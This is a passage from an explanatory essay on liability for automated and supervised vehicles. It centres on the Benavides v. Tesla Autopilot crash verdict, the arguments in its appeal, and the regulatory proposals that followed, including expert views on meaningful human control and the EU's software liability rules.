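US federal law regulates how companies build vehicles, while the states license drivers and write most traffic rules. Neither set of rules fits remote assistants well. No federal standard covers their training, location or the number of cars each may serve, although NHTSA can investigate defects and requires companies to report certain crashes. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, would require manufacturers of automated driving systems to prepare a safety case. The safety case could cover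 remote assistance, but its value would depend on whether the regulator examined how often assistants gave wrong answers.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The Florida verdict concerned a supervised car, whose driver the law expected to do almost everything. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S about 100 miles home from his office in Boca Raton, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In Key Largo, while using Autopilot, he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

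Her family sued Tesla in 2021. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation but let other claims go ahead, along with a request for punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. She wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla "acted in reckless disregard of human life", according to Fortune (2025).

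In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the other two-thirds. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. If that $42.6 million is 33%, the jury valued the whole loss at about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports that McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately and that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement.

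The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three more features:

- a restriction that kept Autopilot from working on that kind of road
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

All of these concern the control Tesla had before the journey began. McGee chose to look for his phone, but Tesla's engineers had already decided where he could use Autopilot and how the car would respond if he stopped watching.

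### The appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) sets out the industry's main objections. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's assistance. The brief argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that Florida law judges a product by what was known and feasible when the company made it. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane might have caused false alarms and rear-end collisions.

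The Chamber objects most to the idea that Tesla had to add more safety features because it had already added one. It warns that if juries reason this way, manufacturers will leave out new technology that could save lives. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

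The Chamber is right that the driver's use of the accelerator makes the case harder. A car that braked while its driver was deliberately accelerating could be dangerous too. And a driver without Autopilot might still have bent down for the phone.

Its argument about adding features is weaker. Automation that steers well can lead drivers to watch the road less, so Autopilot did more than add a layer of protection to an otherwise unchanged car. The company that introduces this risk is well placed to reduce it. In 2017, after the Williston crash, the NTSB asked Tesla and other carmakers to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to monitor drivers better. By 2019 General Motors was selling a hands-free system that worked only on mapped motorways and used a camera to watch the driver, so at least two of the three features were technically possible, even if most cars lacked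 them.

The punitive damages are more vulnerable. They make up 82% of what Tesla owes and are nearly five times its share of the compensation. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible and that the jury had found the driver primarily responsible. The second point does not settle the matter, since a company could cause a minority of the harm and still have acted recklessly. Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, wants the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million if applied to Tesla's share.

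In September 2026, the plaintiffs told the court that the jury had heard enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness, so the division of fault is not final (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

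### Does liability follow control?

For supervised cars, liability often does not match how much control each party has. The law expects the driver to correct mistakes that the driver may have little practice in noticing, and after the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged only the operator. The Benavides jury recognised that the driver and the manufacturer can each control part of what happens. But that lawsuit took four years and decided only one crash, and most such lawsuits never reach a jury.

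*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports the conclusions of 11 experts from universities, research institutes, industry and government. The group agreed that drivers often lack meaningful control at Levels 2 and 3, because they misunderstand their role or do not know which mode the car is in. It also warned that a driver can be nominally liable without being really responsible, so a problem may persist even after a law names the driver as accountable.

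The experts considered it unrealistic to expect a Level 3 driver to intervene whenever necessary. This is a serious objection to always blaming the supervising driver, but a weaker one to the newer Level 3 rules. Regulation 157 partly addresses the problem by making the car stop if the driver does not respond, and the British Act partly addresses it by protecting the driver from prosecution until the takeover period ends. The conclusions come from a discussion among invited experts and are not necessarily the researchers' own, so they are better evidence of which problems specialists recognise than of how often drivers fail.

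Manufacturers also keep control after the sale, because they can change a car's behaviour with a software update. A new EU Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. They generally cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if it came from an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, within their control. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property, but compensation for a purely financial loss like Moffatt's still depends on other law.

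Paying victims does not by itself make future journeys safer, so the experts in Calvert and Zgonnikov's workshop proposed certifying software updates as well as new vehicles, and reassessing drivers as the systems change. Calvert and Zgonnikov argue that regulators can no longer test drivers and vehicles separately. Repeated tests would be expensive for private drivers, and passing one would not show that a driver stays attentive for months. Testing updates with ordinary drivers before release would be easier to enforce, and would put the burden on the company that chose to change the car.
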